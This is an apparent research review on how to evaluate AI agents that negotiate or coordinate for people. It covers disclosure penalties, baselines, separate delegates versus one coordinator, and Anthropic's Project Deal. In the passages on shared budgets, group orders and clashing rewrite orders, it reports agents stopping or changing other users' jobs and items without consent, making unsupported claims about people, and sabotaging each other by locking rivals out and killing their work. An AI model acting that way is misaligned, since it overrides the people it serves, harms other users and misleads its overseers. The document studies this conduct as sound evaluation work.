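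### When people know they face an AI

Zhu and colleagues hid which moves came from the AI so that players would judge the offers on their merits. If people treat a known AI differently, delegates may do worse when the other players know they are AIs.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured this reaction on its own by using only human players and labelling them "Human" or "AI". Groups of three, drawn from 2,234 participants, divided 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Players saw their opponents' labels but did not know their own.

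In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 per round and players labelled human earned £0.879, a gap of about 18%. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 points to the supposed human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players labelled AI also joined slightly fewer agreements, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined.

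Telling participants that the AI was acting for a human made no clear difference to the gap, which was £0.148 with that description and £0.160 when the instructions described the AI as independent. The experiment couldn't rule out a modest effect.

The label mostly shifted money between players. Groups where everyone had the AI label averaged £0.768 per player, only about 5% less than the £0.805 in groups where everyone had the human label. A person who delegates while others negotiate for themselves could therefore lose a lot even if the joint gain hardly changes.

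In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants in a laboratory in Osaka took turns proposing how to divide 100 points, which lost value with every rejected offer. Some faced another person. Others faced a real AI, GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody. In a third condition, the AI's points could count towards another participant's pay.

| Opponent | Average opening offer by people | Unequal opening offers that people accepted |
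|---|---|---|
| Person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| AI, points go to nobody | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| AI, points may go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI less whether or not a person stood to benefit, which fits the finding by Godazgar and colleagues. But they were much less willing to reject an unfair offer when doing so might cost someone money. A delegate always has a principal, so an experiment in which nobody receives the AI's winnings will misjudge how often people reject delegates' offers. The lower offers didn't lead to more failed negotiations. Negotiations between two people failed in 11 of 130 cases, and those between a person and an AI failed in 5 of 520 across both conditions.

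*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with 3,552 participants, that had similar results. People were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew their opponent was a language model. This penalty may depend on how the AI behaves, since *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that it disappears for agents that play fair.

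Direct play is still a sound baseline, because the people in it know they are facing other people. But the delegate arm needs two versions, one that discloses the AI and one that doesn't. Suppose an owner gains $5,000 on average in person, $5,500 through an undisclosed delegate and $4,700 through a disclosed one. The delegate's bargaining is worth $500 to the owner, the buyers' reaction to the disclosure costs $800, and the delegation effect is minus $300 wherever the owner has to disclose the delegate. An evaluator who ran only the disclosed version might conclude that the delegate bargains badly.

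### Which people to compare with

Someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know what would happen otherwise, which for most people is their own imperfect bargaining. Matching people can still look like a poor achievement, because they miss much of the available gain. In the chip game, a program with no language ability beat them easily. An evaluation should therefore compare the delegate with both people and the ideal. In the three-colour games, GPT-4o came out 3 points ahead of people and fell 38 points short of the ideal.

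It is harder to find participants whose negotiating experience matches the principal's. Someone selling a house may negotiate twice in a lifetime, while a company's buyers do it every week. The same delegate could earn $1,000 more than a first-time seller but $500 less than a professional. Participants from a paid research website are a reasonable stand-in for the first-time seller but not for the professional. If the owner would otherwise have hired an estate agent, the relevant comparison is with the agent's result.

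*PieArena* (2026) comes closer to a skilled standard by recruiting students from a negotiation course. Before one exercise about hiring a candidate, the students received targeted instruction in bargaining over several issues at once, to test whether training would let people beat a specially equipped AI agent. The students negotiated against the AI in these exercises. Measuring a delegation effect would also require students to negotiate against each other in the same exercise, as the table of owners and buyers shows.

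### Direct play at a large scale

A company whose agents negotiate 100,000 contracts can't ask its staff to renegotiate them all, but a random sample is enough. The precision of an estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of contracts. If results typically vary by 20 percentage points around their average, 400 randomly chosen negotiations in each arm will measure the delegation effect to within about 3 points.

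Where even that is too expensive, simulations can replace some of the human negotiations. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) suggests using smaller human samples to correct large experiments between AI agents. For example, an evaluator could have language models play the principals in 10,000 cases and find that they capture 62% of the possible gain. People would also play 200 of those cases, chosen at random. If people capture 59% in those 200 cases and the simulated principals 63%, the simulation is 4 points too generous, and the corrected baseline for all 10,000 cases is 58%. Including the full simulation reduces the chance that 200 unusual cases will distort the result. An average correction can still be wrong for particular kinds of cases, such as the most complicated contracts.

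Some negotiations would never take place without delegates. Suppose a buyer could save $200 on a small order by haggling, but the time would cost the company $300, so the buyer would sensibly pay the list price. Now suppose a delegate saves $120 on the order at almost no cost. In an experiment that makes the buyer haggle, delegation will appear to lose $80. Compared with what the buyer would have done otherwise, it gains $120. For small orders like this one, the direct-play baseline is the list price, and researchers need only ask buyers which orders they would have bothered to negotiate.

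## Comparing separate delegates with one agent that serves everyone

Even a well-run direct-play baseline doesn't show whether the principals would have done better if a single agent had served them all. Researchers can find this out with a shared-agent baseline, without recruiting anyone. They keep the users, their requests and the shared resource the same, and change only the number of agents and how those agents can communicate.

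Paliskara and colleagues designed their study to compare separate delegates with one agent that serves everyone. They ran 77 scenarios in which users' requests compete for a shared resource but a sensible compromise exists, and tested up to five models in four arrangements.

- The *coordinator* is one agent that receives every user's request.
- In a *peer-to-peer team*, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other.
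- In a *silent team*, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can't message each other.
- The *solo* agent serves one user who owns all the work, so there are no competing users. The researchers ran it only where it would differ from the coordinator.

The table shows results for two of the models. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible plan's value, and the other two give the share of successful cases.

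| What the users share | Scenarios | Team, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Coordinator, Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 25 | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| A queue for merging code | 3 | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
| A clinic's calendar | 24 | 71% / 65% | 84% / 74% |
| A group order or booking | 25 | 44% / 37% | 88% / 75% |

The coordinator did better in every row. All the scenarios except the three with the merge queue make up MAMUBench, a benchmark the researchers plan to release.

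### A budget that nobody managed

In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers run overnight jobs on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to meter their models. In one scenario, Nadia's 40 jobs are evidence for an executive review on Monday, Viktor's 10 are for a paper, Omar's 40 are routine checks, and Rosa's two can wait until Friday. The jobs need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Every job starts automatically, so if no agent steps in, the budget runs out when each job is about a third done, and none finishes.

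The best possible plan accounts for the limited budget, so the shortage of tokens explains none of the shortfall. Opus 5 teams fell 70 points short of that plan. The Opus 5 coordinator fell 36 points short, so using separate agents added 34. The Sonnet 5 coordinator fell 68 points short, and using separate agents added 20. Silent teams reached only 7% and 2% of the best plan, so messages helped, but not nearly enough to reach it.

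In larger teams, a smaller share of agents did anything. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. To test whether the teams needed someone in charge, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 points. A lead told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in the scenarios with four and eight users.

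This is good evidence that nobody had been setting priorities, but weaker evidence that a team with a lead is better than a coordinator. Every lead was told to spend the budget "where it does the most good per token", while the coordinator's instructions ended "Do your best for everyone", so the difference in instructions could account for some of the result. All the agents also shared one simulated clock, which may explain some of the inactivity, because when one agent chose to wait an hour, every other agent lost that hour too.

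GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an evaluator who looks only at the group's score will favour agents that override other people.

The score also depends on whose jobs the researchers consider important. They assigned each job a value that the agents never saw, though the users' messages implied how the jobs ranked. Rescoring the runs with other values that kept the same ranking hardly changed how many scenarios the coordinator won (22 out of 22 for Opus 5 and 18 to 22 out of 25 for the other models). But Viktor might disagree that a launch review matters more than a paper. A coordinator that drops his jobs can raise the group's score and still leave him worse off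 than a team would have.

### Shared goals and shared priorities

In the merge queue, four users each want a software fix tested and merged before a release deadline, and there isn't enough testing time for all four. The coordinator merged the more valuable of two fixes first in 97–100% of pairs, but the teams did so in only 19–49%. Either the agents put their own users' fixes first, or they didn't know which fixes mattered most. The researchers tried adding several things to the agents' instructions, and the results help separate these explanations.

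| Added to the team's instructions | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 78% |
| Treat the four fixes as one release and agree on an order by value | 84% | 80% |
| The same, with "value" defined as the harm users described if their fix is late | 96% | 85% |
| The release manager's order | 96% | 83% |
| The release manager's order, and the last fix is out | 81% | 98% |

A common goal alone helped little. Opus 5 teams improved a lot once they knew what counted as value, even when no one gave them the order. Sonnet 5 teams needed the order and an explicit decision to drop one fix, but that decision erased the Opus 5 teams' improvement. The last three rows come from only four or five runs per scenario, so small differences between them mean little. Still, a remedy that works for one model can fail for another, and the cause of the problem may differ too.

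### Missing facts and unused facts

The clinic experiment can distinguish an agent that lacks a fact from one that has it but doesn't act on it. Each scenario has a version with *assembled* facts and a version with *scattered* facts. In one scenario's assembled version, Dennis Ashfold, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, phones to say that he has started an antibiotic and needs a blood test today. In the scattered version, he asks only to move next week's test, and more than an hour later his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent while phoning about her inhaler. A single coordinator would take both calls.

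| Model | Assembled: team, coordinator | Gap | Scattered: team, coordinator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1%, 83.3% | 12.2 | 70.2%, 84.6% | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2%, 88.7% | 3.5 | 44.8%, 59.6% | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8%, 96.8% | 4.0 | 56.9%, 92.6% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6%, 89.9% | 0.3 | 44.9%, 70.2% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5%, 92.1% | 9.6 | 67.9%, 76.3% | 8.4 |

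For Sonnet 5 and both GPT models, separate agents did only slightly worse than a single agent when each patient's agent had all the relevant facts, but much worse when it didn't. For Opus 5, the gap was almost the same in both versions, so missing facts can't be the main cause. The logs support this. When Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had every relevant fact by the end in 80% of cases, compared with only 47% for Sonnet 5. The usual mistake in these Opus 5 cases was to book the patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

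Scattering the facts also lowered some coordinators' success rates. Sonnet 5's fell from 88.7% to 59.6% even though it heard every call, so part of the damage comes from failing to connect facts and would remain if a single agent served everyone.

The added instructions that raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% fit this diagnosis. Paliskara and colleagues tried three sets of instructions, all of which included the stricter rule on same-day bookings. For Opus 5, the results were within two points of each other, so the other instructions made little difference. Sonnet 5 reached 91.8% with a set that told agents to act on what another caller said about a patient. Replacing that instruction with advice to stop searching for open slots lowered the result to 82.9%.

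### Why the coordinator is not an upper limit

On the same runs, the Opus 5 coordinator achieved 84.3%, well below the 95.3% of the team with clearer instructions. This may seem to contradict a mathematical argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team's agents derive from C and pass on. Then

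I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A single agent could also write the same messages itself and then follow the team's procedure, so the best possible single agent does at least as well as the team.

The argument is about the best possible use of the information, though, and the Opus 5 coordinator fell short of that. Serving everyone can itself make an agent perform worse. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the chance of an error at each step as depending on how much text the agent must consider. In *μ-Bench*, shared voice agents did worse with groups of four to seven people than with two or three, and even the best agent completed only about 65% of its tasks.

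The clinic result also does not prove that teams are better than coordinators, because the coordinator never received the added instructions. Without them, the team was 13.8 points behind the coordinator. If a coordinator with the same instructions achieved 97%, the gap would shrink to 1.7 points, and most of the original loss would be due to unclear instructions that separate agents handled worse. If the coordinator stayed at 84.3%, the instructions would have fixed a problem specific to teams. To find the cause, an evaluator should therefore try each remedy on both arrangements.

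### Orders placed before the messages arrive

In the fourth environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a request that affects the others. Darius, for example, has coeliac disease and would rather have two cheap side dishes than spend the team's $92 budget on a special gluten-free meal. An order that respects his preference and feeds everyone costs $91.90.

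The agent that placed the order or booking had been sent the request 94–99% of the time, depending on the model, but had it in view only 47–67% of the time. The system held messages until an agent finished its current turn, so an agent could check out before seeing them. Agents honoured the request 56–68% of the time when they had it in view and 19–36% of the time when they did not.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers reran failed cases with one change at a time. They also reran the same cases unchanged, which proved essential.

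| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No checkout until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Nearly half of Opus 5's failures disappeared by chance on a second try, so the rule about reading messages accounts for about 28 of the 73 points recovered. Choosing who could check out made no clear difference. Unread messages explain much of the failure, but agents with the request in view still failed to honour it 32–44% of the time.

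Agents also made changes that went against the request, such as removing an item the user had asked for, in 65–77% of team runs. House rules against changing other people's items without asking raised the share of honoured requests from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, but both shares were still well below those of their coordinators. More than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent. In over half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent stated something about a person that its information didn't support. Opus 5 identified these claims in both its own teams' runs and Sonnet 5's, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's. They also did not establish that the claims or the edits caused the gap between teams and coordinators.

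### What else changes with the number of agents

A coordinator replaces several decision-makers with one and also puts everyone's information in one place. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) separates these two changes using small mazes. First, one agent got a full map. Next, one agent got two copies of the map, each with about half the squares hidden, which together showed everything. Finally, two agents running the same model got one of these partial maps each and had to agree on every move. The drop in performance from the first condition to the second measures the effect of splitting the information, and the drop from the second to the third measures the effect of adding another agent.

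About a third of the 32 models did significantly worse with the split map, and nearly all did worse with a partner. In one failed attempt, one agent gave the row first and the other gave the column first, so they were talking about different squares. They miscoordinated even though both wanted to reach the exit.

The same is true of the coding tasks in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). For each pair of requested features, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues wrote a joint solution that passed every test, so the requests did not conflict. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents still succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing both features. Inherited conflict therefore can't explain the gap. Letting the agents message each other reduced overlapping edits but did not raise the success rate. Both models date from 2025, so the size of the gap may be different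 for newer models.

More capable models do not always close the gap between separate delegates and one agent that serves everyone. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options when each agent held facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, while groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17–36% of the time.

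Some features of the study by Paliskara and colleagues favour the coordinator. They screened the clinic scenarios so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80% of the time, which removed cases that are hard for a single agent, and they did not screen for teams in the same way. The coordinator's requests were also reworded, and in the computing scenarios they arrived as one summary instead of separate messages. Limited computing power does not explain the coordinator's advantage, because the agents had no token limit and the teams used far more tokens than the coordinators.

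The users were simulated, so they could not contact each other to settle the budget. Suppose four real researchers would have achieved 45% of the best plan without delegates. Delegating to an Opus 5 team, which achieves 30%, would lower their result by 15 points. The other 19 points of the 34-point gap between the team and the coordinator would be a loss from being separate parties, which people also suffer.

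### Principals who would refuse to share an agent

A single agent serving both sides of the house sale would know that the owner will take $225,000 and the buyer will pay $235,000, and it could close every workable deal. But it would also have to choose the price, and neither side has much reason to reveal its limit to an agent that also works for the other. If they would never accept such an agent, they could not have gotten its result, and better separate delegates may be unable to match it. None of these experiments let users refuse the shared agent.

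When principals keep information private, a fairer baseline has to respect that privacy too. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had five agents schedule meetings without seeing each other's calendars. They compared the agents with the best schedule a solver could find using all the calendars, and with simple programs that had to exchange information as the agents did. In one program, everyone tells the organiser how disruptive it would be to free each time slot, and the organiser picks the least disruptive. In another, they reveal only whether a proposed slot is possible. An evaluator can then judge how well the delegates did for the amount they disclosed. Agents that revealed little could also leave the others without the information they needed to share the burden fairly.

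Some requests are so incompatible that no arrangement of agents can satisfy them all. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. A single agent given all three orders would also have had to disappoint somebody, so that part of the bad outcome comes from the requests themselves. But the agents also locked each other out of the system and wrote scripts that kept killing their rivals' work. This sabotage didn't come from the requests alone, because a single agent would have had no reason to do it. How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

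## Changing the model or the instructions for the same principals

The agents with clashing orders fought or made peace depending on which model they ran on, even though their orders stayed the same. A *replacement design* uses this kind of comparison to measure how much the delegate matters. Researchers rerun the test for the same principals with a different model or different instructions, then compare each principal's results between the two versions. Because people don't have to do the negotiating, researchers can repeat the test cheaply whenever a new model comes out.

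The drawback is that this method only compares one version of the delegate with another. If every model gets the owner $3,000 less than the owner would have got in person, swapping one model for another won't reveal the loss.

### Comparing each person with themselves

Suppose one seller brings popular furniture to a market and another brings old magazines. The furniture seller closes 8 deals with the weaker of two models and 10 with the stronger. The magazine seller closes 1 deal with the weaker model and 3 with the stronger. If the furniture seller gets the weaker model and the magazine seller the stronger, the stronger model will appear to close 5 fewer deals. Running both sellers with both models shows that the stronger model closes 2 more deals for each seller.

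Researchers can do the same for many people at once by fitting an equation with *person fixed effects*:

deals = person's usual level + market's usual level + d × model + error

Here "model" is 1 for the stronger model and 0 for the weaker, and d is the difference the stronger model makes. The person's usual level accounts for everything about them that stays the same across markets, such as the goods they own, so data from people who had the same model every time add very little to the estimate of d.

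Counterparts can differ too, so a seller's agent may do well only because it met a buyer's agent that gave in easily. In a *crossed design*, every seller's agent negotiates with every buyer's agent (400 pairs for 20 of each), so the averages for agents on the same side cover the same opponents. Running each pair several times also separates luck from effects specific to that pair.

Those 400 results are correlated within each person, because a badly written prompt affects every negotiation that person's agent takes part in. If each person contributes m results, and any two results from the same person have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the results were independent. With ten results each and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 3.7, so 100 negotiations estimate the average about as precisely as 27 independent ones. *Clustering* the standard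 errors by person accounts for this correlation.

Deals in the same market also affect each other, since a buyer who has spent $90 on a bike can't bid for the snowboard. Researchers should therefore cluster by market as well, but this is reliable only with dozens of markets. Rerunning the same market adds to that number and averages out the models' randomness. It doesn't add people, though, so fifty reruns with 69 participants still show only how the models serve those 69.

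### Two models in an office marketplace

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and then their agents traded in four copies of the same market with no human intervention. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know how the markets differed, or that only one of the all-Opus markets would lead to real exchanges.

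| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The first row is estimated from the two mixed markets, with person fixed effects and standard errors clustered by person. A difference of two deals is large because the average participant took part in only five or six.

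The price estimates use fixed effects for each item, so they compare sales of the same item in different markets. Raw averages can be misleading. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. The buyer's model accounts for only $2.45 when the item is the same, so the two kinds of buyer were probably also buying different things. A $2.45 difference still matters when the median price is $12.

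Items that didn't sell have no price, which complicates the comparison. Anthropic notes that the estimates may overstate the models' effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. For a seller, finding a more eager buyer is as useful as haggling well, but an evaluator measuring how well a model haggles would have to give both models the same buyer.

Participants' own rankings were less clear. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the bundle of goods they got with Opus and 11 preferred the one they got with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't notice, but they may have noticed and not much cared. The price difference over six deals is about $15, which may have mattered less to them than getting the things they wanted. The sample is too small to settle this, since 20 of the 28 would have had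 to prefer Opus for statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

### Aggressive instructions

Some participants asked for hard bargaining ("negotiate hard and lowball at first"), while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark the aggressive ones. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more. After adjusting for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions.

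The evidence about models is stronger than the evidence about instructions. Anthropic assigned the models at random and changed them for the same person. Participants chose their own instructions, which stayed the same in all four markets, so the effect of instructions could only be estimated by comparing different people who owned different things. The aggressive sellers may have asked for more because they had better goods, in which case adjusting for the asking price is right. But they may have asked for more because they were aggressive. In that case, because the asking price is part of what a seller tells the agent, adjusting for it removes part of the effect that Anthropic wanted to measure.

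The estimates for instructions are also imprecise. Aggressive instructions raised the chance of a sale by 5.2 percentage points, not far from the 6.6 points for the better model. The p-value of 0.43 implies a 95% range from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 18. For the price buyers paid, the range is from about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus. Project Deal found no evidence that aggression helps, but it could have missed an effect as large as the model's.

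An average effect near zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of a competition in which people designed prompts for negotiating agents, found that dominant agents claimed more of the gain when they reached a deal, while warm agents reached more deals and created more value. MIT Sloan's account of the competition adds that aggressive agents could win strong terms but also caused more impasses. Suppose a seller makes $10 per deal and closes 80% of attempts, for an average of $8 per attempt. If an instruction to push harder raises the gain to $12 per deal but lowers the closing rate to 65%, the average barely changes, to $7.80.

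### A market for books

Project Swap, Anthropic's September 2026 follow-up to Project Deal, compared different instructions for the same person. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and, after a short chat with Claude, sent an agent to trade with the others. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's, but it covers only instructions that the researchers chose, which may be more alike than the ones people would write for themselves.

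Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. The agents' book rankings matched those people's own rankings on only 61% of pairs of books.

This could do harm even if the agents traded perfectly. Suppose two agents swap books because each believes its own person will prefer the other person's book, and each is right 61% of the time. If their errors are independent, both people gain in 0.61 × 0.61, or 37%, of such swaps. In 48% one gains and the other loses, and in 15% both lose. Actual swaps may turn out better, because an agent is probably more accurate about books it ranks far apart.

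If an agent doesn't know its person's tastes well enough, being a stronger negotiator would only help it pursue the wrong book more effectively. To measure the loss from missing information, an evaluator can give each agent its person's full ranking and rerun the swaps with the same model. People swapping books in person would know their own tastes, so this loss is part of the delegation effect. But if all the models work from the same short chat, much of the loss will remain whichever model the evaluator tries.

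Prices can't reveal such a loss either. In Project Deal, one agent bought its person a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which could still count as a good deal if scored on price.

### Instructions that people wrote themselves

The economists Imas, Lee and Misra came close to the opposite conclusion about models and instructions in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). Each participant wrote one playbook for an agent selling a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent buying it. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so every sale created a joint gain of $4,000. Participants' bonuses depended on the average of what their two agents earned, and they could test drafts as often as they liked before submitting.

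This is an induced-value design, so everyone had the same goal. The researchers paired each agent with many counterparts. Who had written the playbooks explained about 73% of the variation in results, according to notes on a talk by Imas published by its organiser, Bronevetsky (2026). If the playbooks didn't matter, the results would have varied only because language models are partly random. The remaining 27% includes that randomness and anything peculiar to a particular pair of agents.

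Measured characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts, including demographics, personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17% of the variation, and numerical representations of the prompts' wording explained 63%. These figures overlap because the agents had no access to the writers' characteristics, which could affect the results only through the prompts. Imas and colleagues call the skill of writing instructions that make an agent pursue one's goal *machine fluency*.

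When the researchers changed the model, it made "not much of a difference", in the words of Imas and colleagues' slides.

### The same car without agents

Imas and colleagues also had people negotiate over the car themselves, which gives their study a direct-play baseline. Each person took one role and bargained in real time with one other participant. The most common result was an even split. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the experiment by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, reports 304 people in the direct-play arm and 299 in the agent arm. Even splits made up about 35% of deals between people and 14% of deals between agents.

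eLLMo also reports that the variance of the results was 16.5% higher with agents and says that delegation amplified human differences. That overstates it. A variance 16.5% higher means a standard deviation only about 8% higher, and Imas and colleagues' slides describe the spread among people as "similar, if not smaller". The firmer conclusion is that delegation did not make people's results more alike, even though everyone had the same goal.

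Delegation changed who came out ahead. According to eLLMo, women did worse than men when selling in person, but women's selling agents did better than men's. So a person's results in direct play may be a poor guide to how they would do with a delegate, even if the delegate follows their instructions exactly.

The arms differed in preparation as well as in who negotiated. Playbook writers could rehearse and revise, whereas people in the other arm negotiated once, live. Someone who rehearses may plan to ask for more than half, so preparation could explain part of the drop in even splits. An evaluator could check this by letting people practise against an AI before they negotiate in person.

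### Why the share depends on the range tested

In a footnote to Project Deal, Anthropic says that its finding on instructions is "somewhat in tension" with that of Imas and colleagues. But both findings can be right, because the share of variation a factor explains depends on how widely the researchers varied it.

Suppose an owner's gain from selling a house depends only on the delegate's model and instructions. Half the owners have a stronger model, which earns them $2,000 more than the weaker one. Half also have better instructions. A gap of g between two equally large groups contributes g²/4 to the variance. The table shows three studies that vary the two factors independently.

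| What the study compares | Gap between models | Gap between instructions | Model's share of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models, polite or firm tone | $2,000 | $500 | 94% |
| Two different models, careful or vague playbook | $2,000 | $6,000 | 10% |
| Two similar models, careful or vague playbook | $200 | $6,000 | 0.1% |

The stronger model is worth $2,000 to an owner in both of the first two studies, but the model would seem to explain almost everything in the first and very little in the second. The model's share also depends on the mix of cases. If only one owner in ten had the weaker model, the model's share in the second study would fall from 10% to about 4%.

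Project Deal resembles the first row. Anthropic compared its smallest model with its most advanced one, a wide range. The instructions came from short interviews that the same model conducted, and aggressiveness was the only feature of them that Anthropic tested. Imas and colleagues let people write whole strategies, good and bad, and counted every difference between those strategies.

The tasks may also have mattered. An agent in Project Deal had to find buyers and sellers for hundreds of items, and a more capable model might do that better. The Camry negotiation was about one number, so a playbook could specify the opening offer and each concession, leaving the model less to decide. To test this, researchers would have to run both models with both kinds of instructions on both tasks.

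An evaluator should report the effect in dollars, along with the models and instructions tested, and treat any percentage as specific to that study. To learn what matters in practice, they need to cover the range of models and prompts that people use.

Even the effect in dollars can change if the factors interact. *PieArena* tested scaffolding, extra software that guides how an agent reasons during a negotiation. The scaffolding helped mid-tier and weaker models a lot and the most advanced ones much less. If careful instructions work the same way, they could be worth $6,000 with a weak model and $1,000 with a strong one. The credit each factor gets then depends on which one the evaluator changes first.

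### When a better delegate only moves money

A delegate that earns more for its principal may be taking the money from someone else. In Project Deal, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through a Haiku agent and for $65 through an Opus agent. The seller's extra $27 came from the buyer, so their joint gain didn't change.

The average effects on price also nearly cancel. If only the seller upgrades from Haiku to Opus, an item's price rises by $2.68, and if only the buyer upgrades, it falls by $2.45. If both upgrade and the two effects add up, the price rises by 23 cents. If Opus cost $1 more per deal, each side would do better by paying for it whatever the other did, but if both paid, the buyer would be $1.23 worse off and the seller 77 cents worse off than if neither had upgraded.

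*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which language models bargained over real consumer products, found a similar transfer. Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable. On a $500 laptop, the buyer would pay the seller about $10 more.

Additional deals are different, because each one can create value for both sides. But the 2.07 extra deals per Opus user in Project Deal don't mean that giving everyone Opus would produce more deals, because an Opus agent may have bought a lamp that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought. The totals offer some support for this. The all-Opus market whose goods were actually exchanged closed 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199. One of those three was also all-Opus and the other two were mixed, so the all-Opus markets averaged more deals than the mixed ones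 only if the second all-Opus market closed more than 205.

To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to change the model both for individuals within a market, which shows what one person gains by upgrading alone, and for whole markets, which shows what happens when everyone upgrades. Project Deal changed the model for individuals, but it had no market in which everyone used Haiku, so it can't fully show the effect of everyone upgrading.

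The evaluator also needs to know how much people value the goods, because prices cancel out when the buyer's and seller's gains are added together. A better model increases the joint gain only by completing a sale that would otherwise have failed or by finding a buyer who values the item more.

The Camry negotiations show the limit clearly, because every sale produces a joint gain of $4,000. If every pair reaches a deal, people gain $2,000 on average, however the playbooks divide the money. Better playbooks can raise that average only by preventing failed negotiations. The other differences between authors only determine who gets the money, even if they account for much of the variation.

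## Working out the shares in a complete example

In the Camry negotiations, every deal is worth $4,000 to the pair. When negotiators bargain over more than one issue, they can reach a deal and still waste part of the gain, so a full attribution has to count poor deals as well as failed ones. The following invented evaluation uses the game in which A and B divide a budget and a block of machine time.

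If A and B could each get everything on both issues, their gains would total 160 points. The most they can gain together is 120, if each takes the issue they value more. An even split of both issues produces 80, and no deal produces 0. Suppose researchers pay participants by the point, randomly assign pairs to negotiate in person or through delegates, and give both groups the same information.

| | Efficient trade (120) | Even split (80) | No deal (0) | Average joint gain |
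|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 96 |
| Delegates | 50% | 20% | 30% | 76 |

People average 0.6 × 120 + 0.3 × 80 = 96, and delegates average 0.5 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 76. Principals who use delegates therefore average 84 points below the ideal of 160, for three reasons.

- Opposed preferences cost 160 − 120 = 40 points, which no negotiator could have recovered.
- The people's own bargaining costs 120 − 96 = 24 points.
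- Delegation adds a loss of 96 − 76 = 20 points.

The first two parts are inherited conflict. Sourbut and colleagues would combine the last two into a single loss of 44, because their theory has no case where principals play for themselves.

Inherited conflict accounts for 64 of the 84 points, or 76%, but 40 of those 64 points were never available. An evaluator who measures from 120 instead would attribute 24 of 44 points, or 55%, to the principals' own bargaining. Delegation loses 20 points either way, so points are safer to report than percentages.

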